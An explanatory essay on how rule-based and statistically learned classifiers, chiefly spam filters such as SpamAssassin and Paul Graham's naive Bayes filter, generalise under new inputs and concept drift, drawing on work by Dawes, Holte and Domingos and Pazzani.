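# How hand-written and learned classifiers generalise to new inputs

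## What a classifier is and what it means for one to generalise

A classifier is a procedure that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, classifies emails as spam or legitimate mail. Its author can write rules that check an email for particular properties, or can have a program calculate from sorted mail which properties count and by how much. Either kind of filter can do well on mail that resembles what the author started from, but people who build classifiers disagree about which kind keeps working when the mail is different.

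An invented email will introduce the vocabulary:

> Subject: Special offers for homeowners
>
> Refinance your mortgage this week. Click here for a free quote.

A filter reduces such a message to features, which are properties it can use, such as whether the message contains the word "click" or whether the recipient's address is missing from the "To" line. Suppose someone writes a filter that adds 2 points for "click", 2 for "mortgage" and 1.5 for "free", and sets the threshold, the score at which the filter blocks a message, at 5. The email contains all three words, so it scores 5.5 and goes to the spam folder. If a program were learning the points instead, this email and its label, "spam", would be one training example.

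The recipient's bank then emails her that her mortgage statement is ready, that she can click to download it and that the service is free. This email also scores 5.5, so the filter blocks it, which is a false positive. "New rates for homeowners, reply today" scores 0 and reaches the inbox although it is spam, which is a false negative. A threshold of 6 would let through both the bank's email and the first spam email. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine-learning course, describes the same trade-off for filters that output a probability, where a higher threshold generally means fewer false positives and more false negatives.

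Even a crude filter can have respectable error rates. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) reported that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. On a thousand spam messages and a thousand legitimate ones, that filter would miss 203 spams (false negatives) and mark 12 legitimate emails as spam (false positives). Each false positive matters more, since Graham thought that for most users missing a legitimate email was ten times as bad as receiving a spam.

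A classifier can have high accuracy and still be useless when most inputs belong to one class. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Tom Fawcett compared someone else's archive of spam from 2002 with the legitimate mail he had saved himself that year, and estimated that spam made up between 67% and 99% of the total, depending on the week. The estimate is probably high, because he counted only the legitimate messages he had kept. Still, in a week with 99% spam, a filter that blocked every message would be 99% accurate but would block all the legitimate mail.

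### Three choices behind "rule-based" and "learned"

The usual labels for classifiers combine three choices that a builder can make separately: who names the features, who sets their weights (how much each feature counts), and what form the decision takes. The form may be a set of if-then rules, a weighted sum like the one above, or a network that feeds the results of many weighted sums into further weighted sums.

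| System | Who names the features | Who sets the weights | Form of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter with hand-set scores | A person, test by test | A person | Weighted sum and threshold |
| Program that learns if-then rules | A person decides to use words; the program picks which | No weights; the program picks the rules | If-then rules |
| Naive Bayes on words | A person decides to use words; the program collects them | The program, from counts | Weighted sum and threshold |
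| Neural network | The program, in its inner layers | The program | Network |

Some programs learn if-then rules from examples. William Cohen's *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail* (1996) describes one that derives "keyword-spotting rules" from sorted mail, and its rules look like ones a person might have written. Naive Bayes combines the evidence of each word as if words were independent within a category. Taking logarithms turns this calculation into a sum, so its decision has the same form as a hand-scored filter's. Of these classifiers, only the neural network learns its features in training. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* introduces such networks with the question of where features come from, and the answer is that each layer computes a new representation from the layer before.

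Real filters mix the choices further. People wrote the tests in SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the filter adds up the scores of the tests that match and compares the total with a threshold, 5.0 by default. A program chose the default scores, so SpamAssassin does not quite fit the first row of the table. According to Apache SpamAssassin, its developers used a genetic algorithm, which produces better sets of scores from earlier ones, and from version 3.0.0 a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. Graham proposed the reverse mixture, a learned filter that treats a property named by a person, such as the missing address in the "To" line, as one more "virtual word".

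Anyone comparing "rules" with "learning" therefore has to check which of the choices differed. If a hand-scored filter with fifty tests does worse than naive Bayes with twenty thousand words, the cause could be the weights or the vocabulary, and the result alone doesn't show which.

### Three demands on a classifier

"Generalise" is just as loose a word. At least three different demands go under it, and a classifier can meet one and fail another.

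A daughter writes, "Are you free on Saturday? Click on the photo for the house I mentioned. Dad thinks we could manage the mortgage." Each telling word is familiar, but the combination is new. Almost every email is new in this way, so a filter that could not handle new combinations would work only on messages it had already seen. The three-test filter fails here because it adds 5.5 points for these words regardless of the words around them. Language researchers call the general ability compositionality. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of how researchers test language-processing systems, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) define it as the ability to recombine learned elements systematically, so that new inputs made from them get the correct output.

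How well a filter handles new combinations depends a good deal on the form of its decision and the units it uses. Fleck points out in *Naive Bayes*, a set of university lecture notes, that a model which counts single words misses the difference between "poisonous" and "not poisonous". In Graham's database, the word "offers" alone had a spam probability of .96. He expected word pairs to separate "special offers", at .99, from "approach offers" (as in "this approach offers"), at .1 or less, but he had not tried it.

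The weight a word should carry can also change over time. Fawcett recounts that "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam until a notorious scam in which the sender asked for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank. A filter trained before the scam would have given those words little weight and let the scam through. A filter trained at the scam's height might well block a legitimate email to someone who has begun to support a hospital abroad: "The clinic in Lagos thanks you for your assistance. Customs in Nigeria released the equipment on Monday." Both filters have the right words as features, but their weights are out of date. Sometimes a phrase's meaning also depends on the setting. In an example from Hupkes and colleagues, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

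The third email reads "Ref1nance your m.ort.gage. Cl.ick he.re." A person can read it easily, but the properties that mark it as spam are not among the features that training supplied. Fawcett collected real examples, including "v.ia.g.ra" and words that spammers had split with invisible formatting code. Graham's filter treats a full stop as a break between words, so it would split "m.ort.gage" into fragments. It would give any fragment missing from its table a spam probability of .4, a value Graham found by trial and error that slightly favours treating the email as legitimate. Fleck's notes describe a more principled method, which reserves a small probability within each category for all unseen words together. Both methods keep the calculation from failing on unseen words, but they add no information about the particular word. Better weights on the old features would not help either. Fawcett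 reports that some filters remove the stray punctuation before scanning and count its presence as further evidence of spam, which amounts to a person adding a feature.

### Distribution shift and concept drift

Some notation makes these differences more exact. Let x stand for an email's features and y for its category. P(x) is the probability that an arriving email has the features x. P(y|x) is the probability of category y given those features: for y = spam, the fraction of such emails that are spam. Multiplied together they give the whole mix of emails and labels:

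P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

The training distribution is the mix that supplied the training examples. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different mix. Concept drift is a change in the mix over time, which Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, write as P_t(x, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(x, y), where t is time. The change can be in P(x), in P(y|x) or in both. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) illustrates the two kinds of change with someone who reads the news. P(x) changes if the papers carry different stories while her interests stay the same, and P(y|x) changes if her interests shift while the stories stay the same. In email, P(y|x) changes when a customer starts to regard a shop's newsletter as spam after once welcoming it.

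The names for these changes are inconsistent. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, reports that authors usually call a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) "virtual" drift, but that some keep "concept drift" for the real kind and call the other "data drift". "Label shift" is more confusing because it has two meanings. Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in P(y|x), but *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses it for a change in P(y), the share of each category, while the contents of each category stay the same.

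For spam, the broad sense of concept drift, which covers every such change, is the most practical because the kinds of change are hard to separate. Fawcett cites one user's measurements over a month in which spam made up anywhere from 32% to 90% of a day's mail. Suppose "mortgage" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail every day. On a day with 90% spam, a thousand messages include 180 spam messages and 2 legitimate ones with the word, so a message containing it is spam with probability .99. On a day with 32% spam, the counts are 64 and about 14, and the probability falls to .82. A filter that blocks above .9, as Graham's did, would block a message on that word alone on the 90% day but not on the 32% day. P(y|x) has changed even though spammers use the same wording and readers still agree on what counts as spam. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*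 (2017) nevertheless classes a change in the categories' shares as virtual drift.

Whether P(y|x) has changed also depends on what x contains, and some apparent changes are due to a missing feature. If a classifier of reviews receives only the words, "it doesn't run" can have opposite meanings in two datasets. If x also includes a feature that names the product, the contradiction disappears. As Hupkes and colleagues observe, the change is then in P(x), or there is no change at all if training covered both products.

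No method can handle every possible change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the inputs look exactly as before, but every cat is now labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". Nothing in the inputs could reveal the switch. Any claim that a classifier will generalise therefore depends on an assumption about what stays fixed. If P(y|x) stays fixed and only P(x) changes, one can collect new unlabelled inputs and give more weight to the training examples that resemble them. This fails for inputs that had no chance of appearing in training, because there are no such examples to reweight. According to the textbook, if P(y|x) itself has changed drastically, there is little alternative to collecting new labels and training again.

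### What a held-out test measures

The standard way to test a learned classifier is to shuffle a collection of labelled examples, train on one part and measure errors on the rest. The held-out emails contain new combinations of features, so the test measures how well the classifier handles those. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a change in how common a word is or how well it predicts the label, because shuffling spreads any such change evenly over both parts.

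In the spam archive that Fawcett examined, the words "nigeria", "lagos", "assistance" and "beneficiary" all surged in week 18 of 2002. A random split of that year's mail would put messages from week 18 in both the training and test parts, so a filter would learn the scam's vocabulary before it was tested. Training on weeks 1 to 17 and testing on week 18 would reproduce the problem that the filter's users faced. A random split does leave a few words that occur only in the test part, but these are rare words from the same source, not spellings that a spammer invents the next year to get past the filter.

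The gap between performance on held-out data and performance on data from another source can be very wide. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned the texture. In language processing, Hupkes and colleagues report that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Over the same period, other studies found that models with top scores on random splits failed when the genre, the population of writers or the phrasing changed. A high held-out score is therefore good evidence of how a classifier will handle new mail from the same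 source, but weak evidence of how it will handle mail from a different one.

### Four views

There are four main views of how to do better. Some people favour hand-written rules, arguing that a person who understands the category can name properties that will hold beyond the examples. Others would keep the features simple and weigh them statistically, using counts from past mail. Advocates of neural networks want training to produce the features too, since the properties that matter may be ones nobody would think to name. The most recent proposal is a written policy, in which someone defines the category in ordinary language and a language model (a network trained on large amounts of text) reads the definition each time it classifies. Hupkes and colleagues give this some support, noting that a model can switch tasks without further training when the tasks are posed as questions in natural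 language. Supporters of the four views disagree about which classifier stays accurate when inputs change, and about which best resists evasion, where a sender alters a message to get it past the filter. They also disagree about how much a person can learn by inspecting each kind of classifier, and about whether the features that networks learn are abstractions, which group cases by what they share, or regularities of one dataset, like the roadside texture.

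## The case for hand-written rules

Someone who understands a category can write a rule for it before anyone has collected an example. Suppose a new bank publishes a list of the servers that will send its mail. That same day, an administrator can write a rule that blocks mail sent in the bank's name from any other server. The rule will catch the first forgery. A filter that learns from sorted mail has no forgeries of this bank to learn from until people have received and labelled some.

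A rule that checks whether a bank's email came from the bank's servers covers unseen cases because a forger can copy the bank's wording and put its address in the "From" line, but can't easily send from its servers. SpamAssassin's manual advises users not to exempt mail from filtering based on the "From" line alone, because spammers routinely forge it. It recommends an exemption that first checks whether the sender was authorised to use the address.

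Other rules follow from a definition. If a company forbids programs as attachments, a test for such attachments applies the policy directly and stays correct on new mail as long as the policy stands. Words like "misleading" are harder to turn into a test, which is one reason some people would rather give the policy to a language model.

A rule is also easy to correct. SpamAssassin has a test for offers of an instant free quote, and a mortgage broker might find that it keeps matching her clients' emails. She can switch it off with one line, `score FREE_QUOTE_INSTANT 0`, and only messages that matched the test will get a different score. To correct a learned filter, she would have to supply labelled examples without knowing how many she needed or which other messages the new weights would affect.

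Poison ivy is an example from outside email. Fleck notes that children learn to recognise it by its groups of three leaflets, which distinguish it from five-finger ivy. Colour is less reliable because it varies a lot within a species. The leaflet count is part of how the plant grows, so a child can use the rule in a wood she has never visited.

The poison ivy rule fails when other plants share the property or when poison ivy lacks it. Strawberry plants also have leaflets in threes, and in winter poison ivy is a bare stem that can still cause a rash. Mistaking a strawberry plant for poison ivy does a child very little harm, so the rule is worth teaching despite its false positives. An email filter with as many false positives would be useless. Some categories have no such cue. Fleck shows two of her colleagues, who both have grey hair and change their shirts, and asks how to describe the difference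 between them to a stranger. She concludes that models built on yes/no features are "incomplete and fragile" and that it is better to learn from examples. Her argument is convincing for faces but less so for a category with a definition or a known mechanism.

### How SpamAssassin combines its rules

Few properties settle on their own whether an email is spam, so SpamAssassin adds up many weak signs. Seewald's *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning* describes a version with more than 500 hand-written tests, each of which either matches a message or doesn't. Some tests apply to the headers, which record details such as the sender and the date. One example in the manual matches a sender's address that has digits, then letters, then digits again before the "@" sign. Other tests apply to the text, such as one that matches a claim to comply with "Paragraph (a)(2)(C) of S. 1618", a bill in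 the US Senate. The test allows up to ten characters between the parts of the reference, so it also matches versions with different spacing or punctuation.

A test's score can be negative if the property it checks for suggests legitimate mail. The default threshold is 5.0. Suppose an email comes from an address that begins "22deals7", has no date, opens with "Dear Friend" and ends by claiming to comply with the Senate bill. The scores below are illustrative.

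| Property of the message | Illustrative score |
|---|---|
| Digits and letters mixed in the sender's address | 1.0 |
| No date in the headers | 1.5 |
| "Dear Friend" | 2.0 |
| Claim to comply with the Senate bill | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.0 |

The total is above 5.0, so the filter labels the message spam. A member of the recipient's choir who writes "Dear friend" from an address with mixed digits scores only 3.0, and her email reaches the inbox. The manual calls a threshold of 5.0 "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. Either would let both messages through.

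Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, explains how his perceptron learns the real scores from a collection of sorted mail. For each message it calculates

f = bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if test i matches and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is that test's weight, and the bias is a constant that the program also learns. It then converts f into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means spam:

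y = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The program compares y with the correct answer, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and changes the weights of the matching tests in proportion to

E = y(1 − y)(answer − y)

If a spam message gets y = 0.3, for instance, E is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147, so the weights of the tests it matched go up. The program goes through the whole collection 15 times by default. It includes extra copies of legitimate messages that match many tests, because those are the likeliest false positives. Finally it rescales the weights so that the borderline between the categories falls at the filter's threshold:

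score = −threshold × weight / bias

A weight of 0.8 becomes a score of 2.0 when the threshold is 5 and the bias is −2. Stern's program took about 15 seconds, compared with several hours for the earlier genetic algorithm, so developers could quickly find out how useful a new test was.

SpamAssassin's developers also compare the resulting error rates with those on a separate subset of the mail, according to *Running the GA to generate scores*. This checks for overfitting, which happens when weights match accidents of the training examples. SpamAssassin's score file gives a target of roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages, though Seewald found that the default scores let most spam through at his institute.

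The program fits all the scores together, so a single score can look wrong. SpamAssassin includes a naive Bayes filter, whose output is scored as a set of tests, one for each range of spam probability. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that the test for a range around 80% can have a higher score than the test for 99%. Messages in the top range usually match many other tests and don't need the extra points. This qualifies the claim that rules are easy to correct, since anyone who edits one score changes a number that was fitted to all the others.

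### Why the last few percent were hard

Graham wrote rules for about six months before he tried statistics. He made a good start with simple rules like the test for "click". But he found the last few percent of spam very hard to recognise, and as he made his filters stricter they blocked more legitimate mail.

A rule that works well on its own can make a filter worse if the existing rules already catch most of the same spam. Suppose rules are tested on a thousand spam messages and a thousand legitimate ones. A rule gains one point for each extra spam it catches and loses ten for each extra legitimate message it blocks, because Graham counted a false positive as ten missed spams. The "click" rule catches 797 spams and blocks 12 legitimate messages, so it gains 797 points and loses 120. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of rules already catches 970 of the spams, and its author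 adds a rule for "act now" that matches 200 spams and only 3 legitimate messages. If the older rules had already caught 190 of those spams but let all three legitimate messages through, the new rule gains 10 points and loses 30.

Rules overlap much more on spam than on legitimate mail. A typical spam has several suspicious properties, so each new rule mostly catches messages that another rule has already caught. Legitimate messages resemble spam for different reasons. A receipt lists prices, a newsletter mentions unsubscribing, and a friend's email may contain a dirty joke. Each new rule can therefore block legitimate messages that the older rules had let through.

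A spam filter's author can write exceptions for legitimate messages that a rule would block, but some spam fits the exceptions too. Suppose she exempts any message with an order number so that receipts get through. Fake invoices also have order numbers, so she withdraws the exemption if the link leads to a site other than the shop's. Then she finds that some real shops send customers to an outside payment company. Twenty such tests have 2²⁰ possible combinations of results, which is more than a million and too many for anyone to decide by hand.

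Graham wrote exceptions of his own, letting through any message that contained "Lisp", a programming language he often wrote about, or his zip code, which appeared in receipts from online orders. He thought this was clever until he found that his statistical filter had picked out both, along with many words he hadn't thought of. This is one programmer's experience with his own mail, and he gives no final error rates for the rules. Still, he thought filters like SpamAssassin were "right in many details" and lacked only a disciplined way to combine the evidence.

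### Crude weights on well-chosen features

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that a rule can combine its inputs in a surprisingly crude way and still predict well. His simplest example predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. In a study of 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often. The rule was right about 40 couples, whereas calling every couple happy would have been right about 30. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, adds that researchers should ask about happiness before the counting starts, because the count can change the answer (one woman decided to divorce after seeing hers).

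Dawes, a psychologist, compared several ways of weighting the same features. Regression chooses the weights that best fit the examples. An "improper" model sets its weights some other way, such as making them all equal. To build one, a person chooses the features and decides whether each counts for or against the outcome. The person then puts the features on a common scale, because a test score in the hundreds can't sensibly be added to a grade average below 4. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

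| Outcome | Cases and features | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 students, 10 measures | .33 and .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students, 3 measures | .19 | .48 | .38 |

The two figures for judges of the Illinois students come from two groups of judges. Dawes lists these as separate studies, but the students and their grades were the same, so they provide only one comparison of equal weights with fitted weights. Equal weights therefore did better in two comparisons and regression did better in one.

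The number of examples per feature probably explains much of the difference. It was 78 for the patients but only 9 for the Illinois students. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per feature before it does better on new cases than equal weights. Equal weights did clearly worse than regression for the patients, although Daniel Kahneman concludes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that an equal-weight formula is likely to be just as accurate on new cases (quoted in Cook, 2013, *Robustness of equal weights*).

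Equal weights can predict new cases better than fitted weights because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, which don't recur in new cases. Equal weights avoid this error because they ignore the sample. They are usually the wrong weights, but this reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1. One person ranks cases by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, so they disagree about which feature matters more. The covariance of their totals is 2 + 2 = 4, and each total has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the totals have a correlation of 4/5, or .80. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions, provided that each feature counts in the right direction.

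His new cases came from the same populations as the old ones, so these results are not evidence about a changed population. The reasoning still partly applies to one, because equal weights stay usable as long as each feature keeps pointing in the same direction. They fail if a feature comes to indicate the opposite class, or if spam acquires a new sign that nobody has listed.

SpamAssassin gives a new test a score of 1.0 if its author doesn't set one, so all such tests are weighted equally. Dawes's results suggest that equal weighting is sensible when a property is so rare that there are few examples of it. For common properties, a large mail collection contains far more than 20 examples per test, so fitted scores should do better, as they did for the patients.

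Dawes thought that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. This supports writing a classifier's tests by hand, but not the rule that combines their results.

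### Rules with one feature

Graham's "click" filter uses a single feature, and would label about 89% of messages correctly if half of them were spam. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested how accurate single-feature rules could be. For each feature, his program, 1R, makes a rule that assigns each value to the most common category among the training examples with that value. It then keeps the rule that makes the fewest training errors. Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading program of the time that learned decision trees, which are branching series of questions. For each of 16 datasets, he trained both programs on a random two-thirds of the examples, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 such splits.

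1R was on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4, but only 3.1 points less accurate on 14 of the datasets. On records of votes in the US Congress, 1R scored 95.2% and C4 scored 95.6%. Sometimes the scores were close because neither program had learned much. On the breast cancer data, 1R scored 68.7% and C4 scored 72.0%, but always guessing the more common category would have scored 70.3%.

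On the other two datasets 1R did far worse. It scored 81.0% on soybean diseases, where C4 scored 97.5%, and 67.6% on chess endgames, where C4 scored 99.2%. A chess expert had designed the 36 endgame features to make learning easy, but no single feature was enough.

Holte's result is now mainly of historical interest. His datasets had between 47 and 8,124 examples, described by features that people had already named, and his random splits drew the training and test examples from the same source. His rules were also learned, so he showed that a simple rule often exists, but not that a person would have found it. *In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte, argued that the small difference in accuracy was significant. On one of his datasets, 1R scored 97.2% and C4 scored 99.1%, which is 28 mistakes per thousand cases for 1R and 9 for C4.

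Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995), in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*, also found 1R surprisingly effective on the standard datasets. But they noted that 1R, like most learning programs, often treats a feature as irrelevant when it matters a great deal in combination with others, and they extended 1R to deal with this. A person who knows how a fraud works can sometimes write the combination directly. A link to a bank's website is common in legitimate mail, and so is a sender outside the bank, but a message that has both and asks for a password is suspicious. SpamAssassin supports rules of this kind by letting an author write tests that have no score of their own and count only as parts of a combined rule.

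## The case for weighing evidence statistically

Graham objected to SpamAssassin's scores because nobody, including the developer, could say what a point meant or how many points the word "sex" should add. A statistical filter works out how much each word should count from how often it occurs in mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. Counting can also turn up signs that nobody would think to list. In Graham's mail, "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic word, and "describe" appeared in none of his 4,000 spam messages.

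### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Counting gives the fraction of spam that contains a word, but a filter needs the probability that a message containing the word is spam. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(spam | x) = P(spam) · P(x | spam) / P(x)

The same equation holds for legitimate mail. Dividing the first by the second removes P(x) and gives the odds that the message is spam:

P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] · [P(x | spam) / P(x | legit)]

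The hard part is P(x | spam), the fraction of spam with exactly these features, because almost every message is new. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each category, so P(x | spam) is the product of the separate frequencies P(xᵢ | spam). Twenty yes/no features then need only 40 frequencies, one for each feature in each category, instead of one for every combination. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

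log odds = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

Each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio and serves the same purpose as a score in SpamAssassin. It is positive for a feature that is more common in spam, negative for one more common in legitimate mail, and zero for one equally common in both.

A statistical filter could deliver the bank's email about the mortgage statement, which the three-test filter blocked. Suppose that "mortgage" is 10 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, "click" 5 times and "free" 4 times, while "statement" is 20 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam and the recipient's surname 50 times. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the odds that the message is spam are (10 × 5 × 4) / (20 × 50) = 0.2, a probability of about .17, so it reaches the inbox. A person writing rules by hand could have given "statement" a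 negative score, but would have had to think of doing so.

The share of spam appears only in the first term. If spam rises from 32% to 90% of the mail while its wording stays the same, the filter can adapt by changing one number.

Naive Bayes needs a correction for words that occur in only one category. Suppose "clinic" occurs in 30 of 1,000 legitimate messages and in none of 1,000 spam messages. Its estimated frequency in spam is zero, which makes the whole product for spam zero, so any message with "clinic" would get through whatever else it contained. Smoothing prevents this by adding a small amount to every count. The usual version, Laplace smoothing, adds 1 to the count and 2 to the total, so the frequencies become 1/1,002 in spam and 31/1,002 in legitimate mail. "Clinic" then favours legitimate mail by 31 to 1.

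A person chooses the amount to add, and that choice affects how much a word counts. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, added 1 divided by the number of training examples. Here that is 1/2,000, which would make "clinic" count about 60,000 to 1.

### Graham's version

Graham's filter of 2002 departs from the textbook formula in several places, mostly to avoid false positives. It splits each message, including the headers and any HTML, into tokens, which are strings of letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs. It counts each token's occurrences in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages and doubles the legitimate count. The token's spam probability is then

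p = b / (b + g)

where b is its occurrences per spam message and g is the doubled figure per legitimate message. A token that occurs 40 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail gets .67, whereas without the doubling it would get .80.

Graham limited p to between .01 and .99, so a token found only in spam gets .99. A token with fewer than five occurrences in total, counting the legitimate ones double, gets no entry in the table, and the filter treats it as unseen, with a probability of .4. For each new message the filter takes the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from .5 and combines them:

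P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

This is naive Bayes without the prior odds, so each token multiplies the odds by p / (1 − p). Graham explained in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that he left out the prior odds because the share of spam in his mail changed so much from hour to hour that it seemed worthless as a predictor.

Most of the spam he received was too easy to identify to be a useful example, with fifteen tokens each indicating spam with a probability of .99. He also published the figures for one spam email he called "quite atypical", and the table converts them into odds.

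| Tokens | Spam probability | Effect on the odds of spam |
|---|---|---|
| madam, promotion, republic | .99 each | × 99 each |
| enter | .908 | × 9.8 |
| quality | .892 | × 8.3 |
| investment | .857 | × 6.0 |
| valuable | .823 | × 4.7 |
| shortest, mandatory | .047 each | ÷ 20.2 each |
| standardization | .073 | ÷ 12.6 |
| sorry | .082 | ÷ 11.2 |
| supported, people's | .090 each | ÷ 10.1 each |
| organization | .125 | ÷ 7.0 |
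| very | .148 | ÷ 5.8 |

The seven suspicious tokens multiply the odds by about 2.2 billion, and the eight innocent ones divide them by about 237 million. The resulting odds are 9.3 to 1, or a probability of .90. Graham's threshold of .9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the filter barely caught this message.

"Republic" had a high probability because it often occurred in Nigerian scam emails, and this message was a different kind of spam. Without the word, the odds fall to 9.3 / 99, or a probability of about .09. A sixteenth token would then enter the calculation. It could be no further from .5 than "valuable", so it could multiply the odds by at most 4.7, raising the probability to about .30, which is still too low to classify the message as spam. Graham admitted that the word's help might look like an accident, but he had found many such accidents, and they tended to help the filter classify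 messages correctly. He thought this one could be partly explained, because dubious business offers often involve countries with "republic" in their names.

The message's probability also depended on the limit of .99, which Graham chose by trial and error and which produces the factor of 99. With a limit of .98, each of the top three tokens would have multiplied the odds by 49, and the probability would have been about .53. The counting is automatic, but a person still decides how much weight to give a word that has occurred in only one category.

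Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had no false positives. Both figures cover only his own mail. The filter's counts also came from his own mail, which he said was the method he recommended. He later said the zero was based on about 4,000 legitimate messages. His training collection was about the same size, and he didn't say whether it contained the same messages.

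In the month to 10 January 2003, a revised version missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages but produced three false positives. Two were newsletters from companies that had just switched to commercial mailing services, whose headers and wording looked much more like spam. By then he had counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages. He didn't trust that rate either, because the sample was small and he regarded each case as a bug he might fix.

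A filter trained on one person's mail also makes mistakes specific to that person. One spam message got past Graham's filter because it contained "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", each of which the filter treated as having a .01 probability of indicating spam. The first four are programming terms and the last was a friend's name. For most people, all five would have been neutral.

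### Why a false assumption can give the right answer

Words in email are not independent. A message that contains "unsubscribe" is more likely than others to contain "mailing", whichever category it belongs to. Domingos and Pazzani investigated why naive Bayes works even when its independence assumption is false. They compared it with three leading learning programs on 28 datasets, using random splits like Holte's. Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5, a later version of the decision-tree program Holte used, on 19 datasets and less accurate on 9. It was more accurate than CN2, which learns if-then rules, on 20 and less accurate on 8. Its average accuracy was 79.1%, slightly higher than 77.2% for C4.5 and 76.2% for CN2.

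Domingos and Pazzani measured how strongly each pair of features depended on each other within the categories, to check whether the features in these datasets were independent. Many of the datasets had substantial dependence, and its average strength explained at most 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes compared with the other programs.

A classifier can choose the right category even when its probability estimate is wrong. If a message has a .51 probability of being spam and naive Bayes calculates .99, the estimate is very poor, but "spam" is still the better guess.

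Naive Bayes can make the wrong decision when two features carry the same information. Suppose "unsubscribe" and "mailing" always occur together, and either one raises the odds of spam from even to 4 to 1. The second word adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies by 4 again and gets 16 to 1. If a third, independent word favours legitimate mail by more than 4 to 1 but less than 16 to 1, naive Bayes labels the message spam when the correct odds favour legitimate mail.

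| Odds from the third word | Correct probability of spam | Naive Bayes | More probable category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 for legitimate | .67 | .89 | Spam in both |
| 10 to 1 for legitimate | .29 | .62 | Legitimate, but naive Bayes picks spam |
| 20 to 1 for legitimate | .17 | .44 | Legitimate in both |

Naive Bayes picks the wrong category only if the odds from the third word are between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. Domingos and Pazzani give the general case for two equally common categories. Let p be the probability of spam given the duplicated feature alone, and q the probability given the other feature alone. The correct rule chooses spam when q > 1 − p, and naive Bayes chooses it when

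q > (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

If all values of p and q were equally likely, the two rules would disagree in about 10% of cases. More duplicate words would make this worse. If ten words always occurred together, naive Bayes would multiply by 4 ten times, and a word pointing the other way would need odds of more than a million to 1 to outweigh them.

The argument applies to a filter that picks the more probable category, which means a threshold of .5. If a false positive is as bad as ten missed spams, as Graham thought, a filter should block a message only when its probability of being spam is above 10/11, or about .91. The probability itself then has to be accurate. If the third word's odds were 1.5 to 1 for legitimate mail, the correct probability would be .73 and the filter should let the message through, but naive Bayes would calculate .914 and block it.

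This weakens one of Graham's main arguments. He preferred a probability to a score because its meaning is clear. In his example, a message contains "sex", which has a spam probability of .97, and "sexy", which has .99, and Bayes' rule combines them to give 99.97%. Those two words probably occur together often, so the true figure is likely to be lower. He also said the exact threshold hardly mattered, because few messages ended up in the middle of the range. Strong evidence may explain some of this, but counting related words separately also pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. In practice, the output is a score whose weights come from data, which is still better than guessing them.

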